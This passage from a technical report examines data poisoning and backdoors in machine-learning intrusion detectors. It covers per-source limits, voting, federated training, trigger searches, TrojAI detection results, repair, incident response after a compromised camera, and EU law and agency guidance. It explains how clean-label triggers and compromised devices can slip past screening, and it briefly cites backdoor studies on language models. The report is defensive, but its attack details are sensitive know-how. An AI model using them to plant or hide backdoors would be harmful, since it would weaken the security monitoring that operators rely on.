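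Labelled attacks often come from a single public dataset. If the operator puts the whole dataset in one partition, the other 10 models have no attacks to learn from. If it copies the dataset to every partition, the publisher can poison all 11 models and the guarantee no longer covers that source. The operator should apply its strictest acceptance checks to any data it gives to every model.

An attacker with several devices can affect several models. In the example, four dishonest devices could turn a 9–2 vote into a 5–6 vote, but only if they were in four different groups that had all voted "malicious". If devices are assigned to groups at random, the chance of this is about 21%. Twenty devices would almost certainly cover enough groups.

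An attacker who can invent identities doesn't need to buy the devices. Cao and colleagues assume that participants can't change their user IDs after registering, but a device can often change its network address.

The operator can treat all devices from one manufacturer as a single source and put them in one partition, so that a dishonest manufacturer also gets only one vote. But then the other models learn nothing about that manufacturer's products. For a common brand of camera, the resulting false alarms would probably be unacceptable.

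### Agreement between sites

An operator with several offices can require agreement between them, for example by treating a new traffic pattern as normal only if at least three offices have seen it. This would stop an attacker who controls a camera in one office, but it would also reject legitimate traffic from a lift controller that exists in only one building. The F-Secure results suggest that the threshold needs to be higher than the number of sites an attacker can reach, and rare legitimate traffic may never meet it. Offices with cameras from the same supplier shouldn't count as independent.

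In *BRFID*, Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026) tested majority voting on CIC-IDS2017. Three simulated sites each trained a random forest of 100 decision trees, and a server pooled the 300 trees for the vote. One site reversed the labels of up to 60% of its training records.

The pooled detector's accuracy stayed between 99.94% and 99.96%. The accuracy of the dishonest site's own trees fell to 84% at the highest rate, and Muallem and colleagues suggest that the server could use such a drop to identify the attacker.

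The attack was weak because the attacker chose the records at random and used no trigger. A clean-label backdoor would leave the site's ordinary accuracy intact, so the server would detect no drop. The 84% figure is also puzzling, since a model trained on mostly reversed labels should give mostly wrong answers. The results come from a single run.

The vote still provides some protection against a backdoor. The dishonest site's trees cast 100 of the 300 votes, so they can force a wrong answer only if at least 51 of the other 200 trees are also wrong. This should be uncommon for familiar attacks but may happen often with new ones.

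### Federated training

Most federated systems average the participants' models instead of letting them vote. In the home system that Nguyen and colleagues attacked, a compromised device influences the shared detector only through the model that its honest gateway sends to the server. If 100 gateways had equal weight, each would contribute 1% of the average. But the server gives more weight to gateways with more data, so a compromised device may increase its gateway's influence by sending more traffic. A cap on the amount of data counted for each gateway would prevent this.

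In one test with 100 gateways, Nguyen and colleagues put compromised devices behind 20 of them. When the attack traffic amounted to 35% of the normal traffic, the shared detector accepted all of the malware traffic. The attack was less successful with compromised devices behind 5% of the gateways or fewer, so the experiment doesn't show that one device in one home is enough. But an attacker who finds a flaw in a popular product could compromise devices in many homes at once.

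The paper also tested two defences. The first sorted the gateways' models into two clusters and discarded the smaller one. With compromised devices behind 25 of the 100 gateways, this worked when the attack traffic was 30% of the normal traffic. At 20%, the defence accepted the poisoned models as normal, and the backdoor was fully effective after three rounds of training.

The second defence scaled down unusually large updates and added random noise to the average. The backdoor still reached 100% success after four rounds, while at the highest noise level the detector's accuracy on normal traffic fell to 94.2%. Limiting the size of each update is more useful against a dishonest gateway. Cao and colleagues note that a single participant who controls its own update can change an ordinary average by any amount, whereas a camera behind an honest gateway can't enlarge the gateway's update.

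Other defences replace the plain average. The server can take the median of each parameter across the participants' models, drop the highest and lowest values before averaging, or choose the model closest to its neighbours. These rules limit the influence of outliers, but Cao and colleagues point out that they don't guarantee that any particular answer stays the same under attack. *XFED* (2026) reports that attackers can get around such rules even when the compromised participants don't communicate.

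Recent studies of federated intrusion detection mostly test an attacker who controls the labels, unlike the one in the camera example. *SecureDyn-FL* (2026) divides a public IoT dataset among 20 participants, 10% to 50% of whom are malicious and try to turn one class of traffic into another. *PenTiDef* (2026), a system for industrial devices, simulates a backdoor by changing the label of any sample whose average feature value exceeds a threshold. Muallem and colleagues also give the attacker control of labels, as does *Label flipping attacks in hierarchical federated learning for intrusion detection in IoT*.

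A compromised camera behind an honest gateway can only send traffic, not change labels. The 2020 experiments by Nguyen and colleagues therefore still seem the most direct evidence about this case, even though their attack used recognisable malware traffic rather than a harmless timing pattern.

The grouping method of Cao and colleagues would give a federated operator a real guarantee, but it would bring back the shortage of data that pooling is meant to solve. To withstand compromised devices behind 20 of 100 gateways, the operator would need at least 41 groups whose models all gave the right answer, so each group would contain only two or three homes.

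## Testing the trained model and removing a bad source

Caps and votes limit how much one source can influence a detector, but they don't show whether a backdoor got through, so the operator has to test the finished detector. The operator also needs a way to undo the damage if a source later turns out to be bad.

### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

*SAGE* (2026), a proposal for cleaning poisoned data, points out that a backdoored detector's accuracy looks normal on clean test data because that data doesn't contain the trigger.

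Test data that includes the poison doesn't reveal the backdoor either. Operators often hold back a random part of their data for testing. If the office holds back 2,000 of its 10,000 rows, about 20 of the camera's 100 poisoned rows will be among them. Those rows are correctly labelled benign and the backdoored detector classifies them as benign, so they count as correct classifications. Only an attack with the camera's timing pattern would expose the backdoor, and the operator doesn't know the pattern, so a useful test has to search for triggers.

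### Varying one feature at a time

Spelter and colleagues propose a search that works as follows:

1. Take a sample of malicious flows and change one feature in all of them, leaving the others alone.
2. Try three kinds of change: add the same amount to every value, replace every value with one fixed number, or replace the values with some drawn from benign flows.
3. Record the smallest change that makes the detector call most of the flows benign (80%, for example), and the highest share that any change turned benign.
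4. Repeat this for every feature.
5. Run the same search on a baseline model, which has the same design but learned from a small trusted set.
6. Rank the features by how much the two models differ.

The baseline is essential because some features easily sway even a clean detector. In one test, the researchers poisoned the rate of return packets (those sent back to whoever opened the connection). This feature ranked first with the baseline but only 21st without it. The top four features in the ranking without the baseline were unpoisoned, but they needed much smaller changes to make the detector label attacks benign.

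For each feature, let a be the two models' difference in the smallest change needed, divided by the largest such difference for any feature. Let b be the same for the share of flows turned benign. The feature's score is

score = (a + b + √(a² + b²)) / 3

When the researchers poisoned flow duration, that feature had the largest difference in the change needed, so a was 1. Its difference in the share turned benign was 0.1625, and the largest for any feature was 0.185, so b was 0.88. This gives a score of 1.07.

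| Poisoned feature | Score | Rank | Highest score of any other feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow duration | 1.070 | First | 0.667 |
| Rate of return packets | 0.986 | First | Not reported |
| Total time between return packets | 0.889 | Second | 0.914 |

In the last case, the top-ranked feature was the rate of return packets. This rate is closely related to the poisoned feature, so an analyst who examined both would probably find the trigger.

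An operator can't tell from the scores whether a detector has a backdoor. The feature with the largest difference in the change needed always gets a = 1, and therefore a score of at least 0.667, even if nobody poisoned the data. Spelter and colleagues don't report the scores for a clean detector. An operator could train several detectors on trusted data and compare them with one another to see how high the scores go by chance.

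Triggers that involve several features are a bigger problem. The researchers planted backdoors in two pairs of features and showed that they worked, but gave no diagnostic rankings for those pairs. They acknowledge that spreading a trigger across several features may weaken the signal from each one. Searching combinations of features soon becomes impractical as the combinations get larger, since 80 features form 3,160 pairs but about 24 million groups of five.

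Real triggers will often involve several features at once. If the camera delays its packets, it changes the flow's duration, the gaps between packets and the packet rate. One of these features might still stand out, but nobody has shown this.

### Tracing a decision through the network

Høyheim and colleagues examine the detector's internal computation instead. They study neural networks whose internal units output zero unless their input is positive. For any one flow, the units that output zero have no effect, and the rest of the network computes a weighted sum of the flow's features. Each feature contributes its weight multiplied by its value. An active path is a chain of connections from a feature to the output that passes only through units with nonzero output.

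The method assumes that a trigger pushes the detector towards "benign" in much the same way every time. It calculates the contributions for every flow that the detector classifies as benign, groups similar flows into clusters, and compares each cluster with the largest one. An analyst then examines the features that differ most.

In the experiments, the trigger was an unusual time-to-live value (the counter that limits how far a packet can travel). The highest value in a flow was normally between 62 and 64, and the researchers set it to 66 in 1% of the data. They relabelled the malicious half of the altered flows as benign. The method put 3,233 of the 3,236 flows with the trigger in a cluster of their own. When the trigger also set the lowest value to 61, the separate cluster contained 3,143 of 3,573 such flows.

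To remove the backdoor, the researchers deleted the connections from the trigger features that the suspicious cluster typically used. This required no retraining.

| Trigger | Attacks with the trigger caught, before removal | After removal | Ordinary attacks caught, before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 5.2% | 90.9% | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| Two features | 0% | 90.5% | 90.9% | 90.9% |

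The repair is impressive, but the trigger was easy to find. No clean flow had a highest value of 66, so simply counting the values would also have revealed it. The contributions were less distinct with two features than with one, and Høyheim and colleagues warn that the method may be weaker against triggers that use more features.

They tested only poison with altered labels. When an attacker puts a trigger on malicious flows and marks them benign, the network has to rely heavily on the trigger to match the false labels. Clean-label poison doesn't force this reliance. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes how a model can instead learn the trigger as another ordinary feature of the class. The camera's timing pattern might therefore not form a separate cluster.

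The method doesn't need a trusted set, but it needs data that contains the trigger, which an operator who bought a finished detector may not have. It doesn't work on decision trees. It also can't distinguish a backdoor from a spurious pattern that the detector learned by accident, so the analyst has to know that time-to-live is a poor basis for classifying traffic as harmless.

### What TrojAI concluded

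The largest body of evidence on testing trained models comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives its final results. Research teams wrote programs to detect backdoors, and NIST ran them on models that the teams had not seen. The programs usually had no access to the training data, so the results are most relevant to an operator who buys a trained security model.

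Two approaches did best. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights. It is fast but less reliable on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer. The feature-by-feature search is a simple form of this. Trigger inversion was arguably more successful than weight analysis, but it takes much more computation.

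One round of NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* used ResNet18 and ResNet34 models trained to separate botnet traffic from benign traffic. These architectures are designed for images, and each model received the first 784 bytes of a session as a small greyscale image. The poisoning was clean-label, and the trigger changed only the contents of benign packets.

The programme scored detection by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5. Trigger inversion scored 0.71 on the botnet round. In 15 of the other 16 rounds for which Reese and colleagues list trigger-inversion results, the best score was above 0.9. Weight analysis scored 0.72 on what appears to be the same botnet round.

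A score of 0.71 would help an investigator decide which of 50 detectors to examine first, but it is weak evidence about any single detector. The teams also had example models known to be clean or backdoored, which few operators have.

Backdoors that work only some of the time can be harder to detect. Four detection programs had found every reliable backdoor in one set of language models, but when NIST's partners tried them on 12 models that included less reliable backdoors, the worst program did about as well as guessing. In another round of testing, weak backdoors made little difference to detection. This matters for models trained on network traffic because the disguised triggers that survived screening also worked only some of the time.

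TrojAI also found that clean models develop weaknesses by learning false shortcuts, and that these set off false alarms. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) explains that a class with unusually strong natural features can look suspicious even in a model that nobody has attacked. An operator should still fix such a weakness, because an intruder could exploit it, but it isn't evidence that any data source is bad.

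Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance is still an unsolved problem. They recommend combining model tests with careful data sourcing, provenance checks and monitoring.

### Repairing a detector

Pruning disables the internal units that carry a backdoor. Spelter and colleagues compare how each unit responds with and without the suspected trigger. They then disable the units one at a time, starting with those that contribute most to the attack, until the attack success rate falls below a chosen limit. Finally, they fine-tune the network by training it a little more on clean data it has not seen before.

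They tested this on backdoors planted at five poisoning rates. At four of them, the attack success rate fell to 0.03 or less. At the fifth, 0.005%, it fell only from 1.00 to 0.26, and the paper doesn't explain why. An operator might not notice such a failure, because measuring the attack success rate requires the real trigger. If the diagnostic identified the wrong feature, the operator would also prune the wrong units.

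Selective Amnesia doesn't require a known trigger. It first trains the network on clean data with random labels until it forgets both its normal task and the backdoor. It then trains the network on correctly labelled clean data to restore the normal task. Severi and colleagues adapted it to a neural network that detects botnet traffic, and the result depended heavily on how much clean data they had:

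- With clean data equal to 1% of the training set, the attack still worked.
- With 5%, the attack success rate fell from about 0.65 to 0.30.
- With 10%, it fell further, but the attack still sometimes worked.

Five percent of a training set of 10 million flows is 500,000 flows. An operator with that many trusted flows should also try training a new detector on them alone, so that it doesn't inherit a backdoor from the old one. The new detector might be less accurate, particularly on rare traffic, but the operator can measure that loss, which isn't possible for the part of an unknown backdoor that survives a repair.

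Severi and colleagues didn't try Selective Amnesia on decision trees, because there is no well-defined way to fine-tune them. They point out that security models are usually small and take fairly little computation to retrain, so retraining is probably the better choice whenever the operator still has the data.

### The need for trusted data

Most of these methods depend on the thing the operator lacks.

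| Method | Trusted data needed | What it needs to know about the trigger | Tested on clean-label traffic poisoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-by-feature comparison | A small set for the baseline | Nothing | The paper doesn't say |
| Active paths | None | Data that contains it | No |
| Pruning and fine-tuning | A small set | Which features it uses | The paper doesn't say |
| Selective Amnesia | More than 5% of the training set | Nothing | Yes |

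The methods are useful only because a trusted set can be much smaller than a training set. If the operator could be sure that a large, varied set of traffic was clean, it would have little reason to worry about the rest. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) reports that a set smaller than 1% of the data is enough for some defences, provided it is clean. In the botnet results, however, 1% was not enough for Selective Amnesia.

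Software can try to pick a clean set out of untrusted data. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) starts with a few records from each class that pass a very strict test and gradually adds more, assuming that poisoned records are a minority in every class. The clustering defence by Severi and colleagues similarly treats the largest group of benign records as clean. Both choose typical records, which can still come from a dishonest source. If a trigger designed to look typical got into the trusted set, the baseline would share the backdoor it is supposed to reveal.

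Expert review is slow and has a similar weakness. If an analyst needed one minute per flow, reviewing 100,000 flows would take about 1,700 hours, or ten months of full-time work. The analyst would still approve the camera's poisoned uploads, because nothing in a single flow shows that its timing was deliberate.

It is better to control where the traffic comes from. An operator could build a trusted set as follows:

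1. Buy a few devices of each important type through ordinary shops, so that an attacker can't easily target the order, and choose several manufacturers.
2. Install fresh software, put the devices on an isolated network, and record them with a sensor that the operator controls.
3. Have staff use the devices normally, and run known attacks from a separate machine so that the labels are certain.
4. Sign the recording and keep it out of ordinary training, so that it remains an independent check.

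Collecting enough traffic this way is quick. Nine devices as busy as those in the earlier example would produce 500,000 flows in a day and a half. The main costs are the equipment and perhaps several weeks of staff time, and the operator would have to repeat some of the work as devices and software change.

Making the traffic realistic is harder. A laboratory has no lift controller that calls a maintenance company once a month, so a baseline trained there would give different results from the real detector on such traffic even if nobody had poisoned the detector's training data. The operator could add recordings from its own inventory of devices, but it would have to rely on the same checks that the baseline was meant to supplement. A dishonest manufacturer could also have poisoned the new devices. Training several baselines, each without one manufacturer's devices, would help because a trigger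 planted by one manufacturer should be missing from the baseline that excludes its devices.

### When a source turns out to be bad

Suppose the office trains a new detector on the first of each month, using the previous 90 days of traffic. On November 10, the camera's manufacturer reports that intruders had controlled its update server since August 14. The office should respond in this order:

1. Disconnect the camera, stop all retraining, and preserve the camera's software and recordings as evidence.
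2. Decide how far back to go. The manufacturer's date may be only the earliest intrusion it has found, so the office should look for the last date on which it has good evidence that the camera was sound. In this example, that evidence supports August 14.
3. Use the lineage records, which link each model to its training data and each row to a device and capture file, to find everything the camera's traffic has affected.
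4. Withdraw or restrict the affected detectors.
5. Retrain from scratch without the camera's traffic from the suspect period.
6. Compare the old and new detectors.
7. Run the new detector on stored traffic from the months when the affected detectors were in service.

Step 3 can turn up more than the obvious models:

| Item | Connection with the camera | Action |
|---|---|---|
| August 1 detector | Trained before the suspect period | Return it to service for now |
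| September, October and November detectors | Trained on the camera's suspect traffic | Withdraw them, but keep copies |
| Warehouse detector | Fine-tuned from the October detector | Restrict it until a replacement is ready |
| 40,000 automatic labels | Assigned by the October detector | Check them or assign them again |
| Trusted set | Includes traffic that the camera sent in September | Remove those rows and rebuild any baselines |

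The warehouse detector never received any of the camera's traffic, but it could have inherited a backdoor from the October model. Switching the detector off immediately might do more harm than good, because it still catches ordinary attacks. The warehouse could keep using its alerts, run a signature-based detector alongside it, and stop dismissing other tools' warnings just because it labels the traffic "benign".

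The office should train a new model on the remaining data and keep the other settings the same, because the backdoor might survive if it only fine-tuned the November detector. It should train several copies of both the old and new versions to allow for small differences between training runs.

The office can compare the old detectors with new ones trained without the camera's data by giving known attacks timing values from the camera's suspect traffic and counting how many each detector calls benign. An ordinary accuracy test would again show little. If the old detectors miss 90 out of 100 attacks and the new ones miss 4, the camera's data almost certainly caused the old ones to miss such attacks. The office should repeat the test after removing the data from a different, unaffected camera instead. If the number of missed attacks falls just as much, the cause may be the loss of camera traffic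 in general rather than a backdoor.

Once the office knows which source is bad, it largely doesn't need a separate trusted set, because the detector trained without the camera serves as the baseline. The suspect recordings may also provide examples of poison. *SAGE* uses a small number of examples, individually verified as clean or poisoned, to find similar records in the rest of the data. This could reveal a second camera sending the same pattern. But not everything a compromised camera sends is poison, so the office would first have to work out which of the camera's flows were poisoned.

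The last step is easy to forget. If the intruders used the backdoor in October, the detector raised no alarm and the attack may still be in progress. The best traffic to examine first is what the old detector classified as benign and the new one classifies as malicious.

### If nobody kept lineage records

Without lineage records, the office can disconnect the camera but can't remove what the detectors learned from it. Training rows often leave out the device's address, so nobody can tell which came from the camera. The office then can't retrain without the camera's rows, make the comparison, or identify the other models and labels those rows affected. Spelter and colleagues note that cleaning the data depends on access to the original training set, which many organisations won't have kept.

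The office may be able to recover some of the history. If it still has the original captures, it can use old network logs to match addresses to devices and then compute the features again. File dates may show which models are older than August 14, although copying a file can change its date. In a federated system, the server never had the traffic, so its operator would need stored copies of each gateway's updates to rebuild the model without a particular gateway.

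If none of this works, the office has to treat as suspect every detector trained since August 14 and any whose training date it can't establish. It can collect new traffic without the camera and train a replacement, which could take the full 90 days. Meanwhile, it can test the old detectors for backdoors, but finding none wouldn't justify returning them to normal service.

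## Meeting official guidance and law

Without lineage records, the office in the last example couldn't remove what its detectors had learned from a bad camera. Government security agencies have recommended keeping such records since at least May 2025. But most official advice on training data is voluntary, and the main binding rules, those in the EU's AI Act, probably don't apply to most intrusion detectors.

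### The 2025 guidance on outside data

The US National Security Agency and five other agencies, from the US, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, give the most detailed advice in the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). An operator that follows it when using somebody else's dataset would do roughly the following:

1. Compare the downloaded files with the publisher's hashes, and discard any that don't match.
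2. Check the data, as far as possible, for malicious or inaccurate material, and sign it on arrival.
3. Keep it in a signed database that allows additions but no changes. Each lasting revision becomes a new entry, signed by whoever made it.
4. Verify the database's certificate whenever a training run opens it.
5. If that check fails, abort the training and audit the whole database.

The agencies want the same standards for user feedback, which would include customers' reports of false alarms.

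With the fifth step in place, if somebody altered 100 stored rows the night before the office's monthly training, the program would stop instead of producing a backdoored detector. The audit might take days, but the office could keep using the previous month's detector in the meantime, as long as the rows were altered after that detector was trained.

Some of the agencies' other advice is weaker. They suggest adding clean data so that the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples. That may work against false labels, but the language-model experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that a backdoor can survive heavy dilution. The agencies also advise against storing suspicious data. An operator that took this literally would destroy recordings that could later reveal the trigger or help find a second bad device.

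The agencies acknowledge that subtle edits that look valid to human reviewers are harder to stop. They call filtering training data for large general-purpose models a "best-effort endeavor".

### The revision of March 2026

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* covers models, software, hardware and outside services as well as data. The agency first published it in October 2025 and issued a revised edition in March 2026 with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the US.

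Both editions acknowledge that checksums and digital signatures only compare data with its source and can't reveal changes made before publication. The agencies add that poisoning is especially hard to detect when the data was compromised at the source.

In a separate list of changes, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlights the new advice on quarantine, model testing and risk management. The two editions also differ in smaller ways.

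| Subject | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside data | Review it before use | Also keep it on isolated systems and test it for poisoning first |
| Testing the model | Compare live results with expected or past ones | Also make sure nobody has poisoned the reference data |
| Suppliers | Put security requirements in contracts | Also investigate how suppliers handle data, and require a bill of materials for AI |
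| Training several models on different data | Recommended | Recommended, but perhaps impractical where the risk is lower |
| Security tools | Their effectiveness can be hard to verify | Also assess them before relying on them |

The warning about reference data matters most for intrusion detectors, because Spelter and colleagues' search for triggers depends on a clean baseline. The quarantine advice is vaguer, because the agencies don't define the "base level of security" that operators should verify before moving data to internal systems. An operator could scan a traffic dataset for malware, find none and reasonably believe it had complied.

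Customers who buy a finished detector have their own guidance in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026). It includes questions to put to vendors, such as:

- How does the vendor protect the system against poisoned training data and abuse of feedback?
- Which customer data does it keep or use for retraining?
- Can it show where the model came from and how it developed?
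- Can the customer return to an earlier version without disrupting security?

The agency tells buyers to test the product on their own networks rather than rely on vendors' claims and demonstrations. Such a test is useful for measuring false alarms but, like other accuracy tests, would probably miss a backdoor.

### What a supplier's certificate is worth

In the 2025 guidance, the NSA and its partners say data users should "strongly consider" requiring suppliers to provide a formal certificate stating that their systems are free from "known compromised data".

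That statement covers only what the supplier knows, so a supplier that has never looked can sign it, as can one that has searched carefully and found nothing. A careless supplier may even find it easier to sign, because a careful one is more likely to find something it would have to disclose.

The laboratory behind the hypothetical Quayside-IoT dataset could honestly sign such a certificate today because it knows of no poisoning, even though it doesn't know what the volunteers did with their cameras.

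The agencies ask more of curators, the people who assemble a dataset. They want curators to certify, to the best of their ability, that the dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material at the time of publication. This is a claim about the data itself, but hardly anyone could support it for a large traffic dataset. The errors in CIC-IDS2017 went unnoticed for years, even though they were much easier to find than a clean-label backdoor.

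A certificate can still help a customer hold a supplier responsible for concealing a known problem, and it gives a named person a reason to ask questions before signing. But it shouldn't replace any of the operator's own checks.

The same guidance contains a better idea, which is that suppliers should describe their filtering methods and provide evidence, such as test results, that the methods work. For traffic, an operator could ask for:

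- the screening method, its settings and the date of the search
- the share of deliberately planted poison that the method removed, for both conspicuous and disguised triggers
- the number of devices each party controlled, and their share of the flows
- a promise to report any later discovery within a fixed number of days
- the right to audit these answers, which the March 2026 guidance also suggests putting in contracts.

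A supplier might have to admit that its screening misses most disguised triggers. That admission is less reassuring than a clean certificate, but the operator can use it to decide which other checks it needs.

### NIST and ETSI

The taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev and colleagues is a reference work and sets no requirements. It classifies poisoning attacks and discusses the limits of defences such as cleaning the training data. The March 2026 guidance links its advice on poisoning to the taxonomy's categories, and the Australian Signals Directorate was still recommending the 2025 edition of the taxonomy in May 2026.

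NIST's Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework's goals include keeping an inventory of important data and protecting the integrity of stored data. An operator could use these two goals to organise its records for each traffic source, but neither requires finding out whether a source was honest.

ETSI, a European standards body, based its standard EN 304 223 on a code of practice that the British government published in January 2025. The code tells developers who use public training data to record where and when they obtained it, because poisoning will probably be discovered only after training, if at all. This is sensible for traffic datasets, since a dated record lets an operator quickly check whether it used a version later found to be poisoned.

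None of these documents binds a private company by itself. A customer can make any of them compulsory through a contract, and a government can do so through a law or its purchasing rules.

### Whether the AI Act covers intrusion detectors

The AI Act is binding, and its Articles 10 and 15 deal with training data. They apply to "high-risk" systems, and mainly to the provider. The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. An operator that builds a high-risk detector for its own use can therefore be a provider.

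Under Article 10, the provider must manage and document matters such as the data's origin, collection, labelling and cleaning. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Following these rules would have exposed some of the faults in the public traffic datasets. The rules are poorly suited to clean-label poisoning, because the office camera's 100 rows are genuine traffic with correct labels, so they arguably contain no errors.

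Article 15 requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data. It doesn't prescribe a method or set an acceptable attack success rate.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them from August 2026, partly because the technical standards meant to help providers comply were late. They now start on December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. The amendment didn't change the wording on data origin, errors or poisoning.

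Many intrusion detectors will probably never have to comply with the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act covers AI that serves as a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply. But the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) excludes systems used solely for cybersecurity from this category. Its examples include a decoy system that identifies attackers and a tool that helps to detect unauthorised access.

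The word "solely" matters because a detector that examines packets but also detects dangerous water pressure could be high-risk. The Commission's examples of safety functions include detecting abnormal behaviour in the operation of infrastructure, if this directly protects people or equipment from physical harm.

The exclusion also doesn't cover regulated products. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a product's cybersecurity component can be high-risk if its failure could endanger people or property and the product needs an outside safety assessment. The Commission counts missed detections and false alarms as possible failures, provided the danger is more than theoretical.

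| Detector | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Watches an office network | No | It has no listed use and isn't part of a regulated product |
| Watches an electricity company's network for intruders only | No | It is used solely for cybersecurity |
| Watches a waterworks' network and stops pumps at dangerous pressures | Yes, if the government has designated the operator as critical | It directly prevents physical damage |
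| Protects a medical device that needs an outside assessment | Yes, if its failure could injure a patient | It is a safety component of a regulated product |

These answers apply the Commission's draft to invented cases. The Commission published the draft for consultation in May 2026, before the amendment became law. The amendment narrowed the meaning of "safety function" but kept the rule that a component can qualify because its failure would be dangerous, so the answers should still hold.

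Because of the exclusion, the electricity company wouldn't have to meet the Act's rules on poisoning, even though an intruder who got past its detector might eventually cause a blackout. The argument for the exclusion is that the Act is about safety and fundamental rights, and that the EU has separate laws on cybersecurity. This would be more convincing if those laws dealt with training data in similar detail.

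If a detector is high-risk, the amended Act also requires a written agreement between the provider and any outside supplier of tools, services or components. The agreement must specify the information and help the provider needs to comply. Datasets are not named among the things supplied, so it is unclear whether a company that sells traffic recordings would count as a supplier. Anyone who publishes a component under a free and open-source licence is exempt, which could exclude many public datasets even if datasets count as components.

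### Duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers hardware and software sold in the EU, including most connected cameras, and does not exempt security products. It lists intrusion detection systems as important products that need an outside assessment. Its main requirements, which apply from December 11, 2027, include protecting data from unauthorised changes, checking third-party components with due care and listing a product's software components.

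The Act's requirements mostly concern the finished product. A vendor would have to consider whether someone could tamper with the detector on a customer's network, but the Act has no equivalent of Article 10 for the traffic used to train the detector. A detector that an operator builds only for its own use is generally outside the Act because nobody sells it.

The two Acts overlap for high-risk detectors. The European Parliament and Council confirmed in the 2026 amendment that a product that meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act also satisfies the cybersecurity part of Article 15. One condition is that the manufacturer demonstrates the level of protection Article 15 requires. The duties on data in Article 10 still apply.

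Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to the authorities. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem and also inform affected users.

This duty could help an operator whose training traffic comes from other companies' devices. In the earlier example, intruders controlled the camera manufacturer's update server from August 14, and the office heard about it on November 10. If the manufacturer had discovered the intrusion in September, it would have had to tell its customers then, and the office might have avoided training two more detectors on the camera's traffic. The duty starts only when the manufacturer finds out, so it wouldn't have helped if nobody had noticed before November.

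A vendor might also have to report a backdoor in a commercial detector. If the vendor learned that intruders were using it, the backdoor would seem to fit the Act's broad definition of an exploited vulnerability, though the definition wasn't written with training data in mind.

### What an auditor could verify

An auditor can more easily confirm that an operator followed a procedure than confirm that the procedure worked. The last column of the table shows how each requirement would affect the office camera, which sends valid traffic with a harmless timing pattern.

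| Requirement | Binding? | What an auditor could verify | Effect on the camera's poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes, signatures and a record of changes | No | The hashes match and the signatures are valid | Preserves it, but makes it easier to remove later |
| Stopping training after a failed check | No | Training stops when the auditor alters a test copy | None |
| Supplier's certificate | Only through a contract | Who signed it, and what they did to find out | None, unless the supplier knows about the camera |
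| Quarantine and testing | No | Where the data was stored, and the test results | Depends on the test |
| Screening for unusual records | No | How much planted poison it removes | May remove some |
| Several models that vote | No | How the operator divided the data | Limits it if each device's data goes to one model |
| Documented data origin (Article 10) | For high-risk systems, from 2027 or 2028 | The documents match the files | Identifies the camera as a source |
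| Measures against poisoning (Article 15) | For high-risk systems, from 2027 or 2028 | Which measures exist, and their test results | Depends on the measures |
| Reporting exploited flaws and severe incidents | For manufacturers, since September 2026 | When the manufacturer found out, and when it reported | Warns the office if the manufacturer discovers a break-in |

The audit in the second row is the most useful because the auditor doesn't have to trust any documents. Planting known poison in a copy of the data tests the screening, also without relying on documents. Most of the other checks compare one record with another, and a dishonest source can supply consistent records.

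### Valid traffic from a hostile device

Very little of the official advice covers a device that follows every protocol but sends traffic chosen to teach the detector what its owner wants. The agencies' screening advice relies mainly on poisoned records being statistically unusual, but the disguised triggers that Severi and colleagues tested often weren't unusual enough to be caught this way.

The NSA and its partners recommend combining several models, as voting does, because poisoned data may affect only some of them. But they don't say that each device's traffic should stay in one partition of the training data. An auditor could therefore record that an office uses voting even if one camera's traffic is used to train every model.

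The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend comparing models trained on different data and investigating those whose outputs differ. This comparison would reveal a backdoor only if the test inputs included the trigger.

The 2025 guidance also includes a rule to trust an item collected from the web only if it appears on many different websites. The equivalent for traffic would be to require agreement between independent sites. This would stop the lone camera but has the drawback already described for rare devices such as the lift controller.

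None of these documents limits how much of the training traffic one party may supply, or calls for operators to record who controlled each device. A careful provider might record the devices' owners because of Article 10, which covers the data's origin but doesn't mention device owners. The office could follow all of the voluntary guidance, keep perfect records and still train its detector on the camera's 100 rows.
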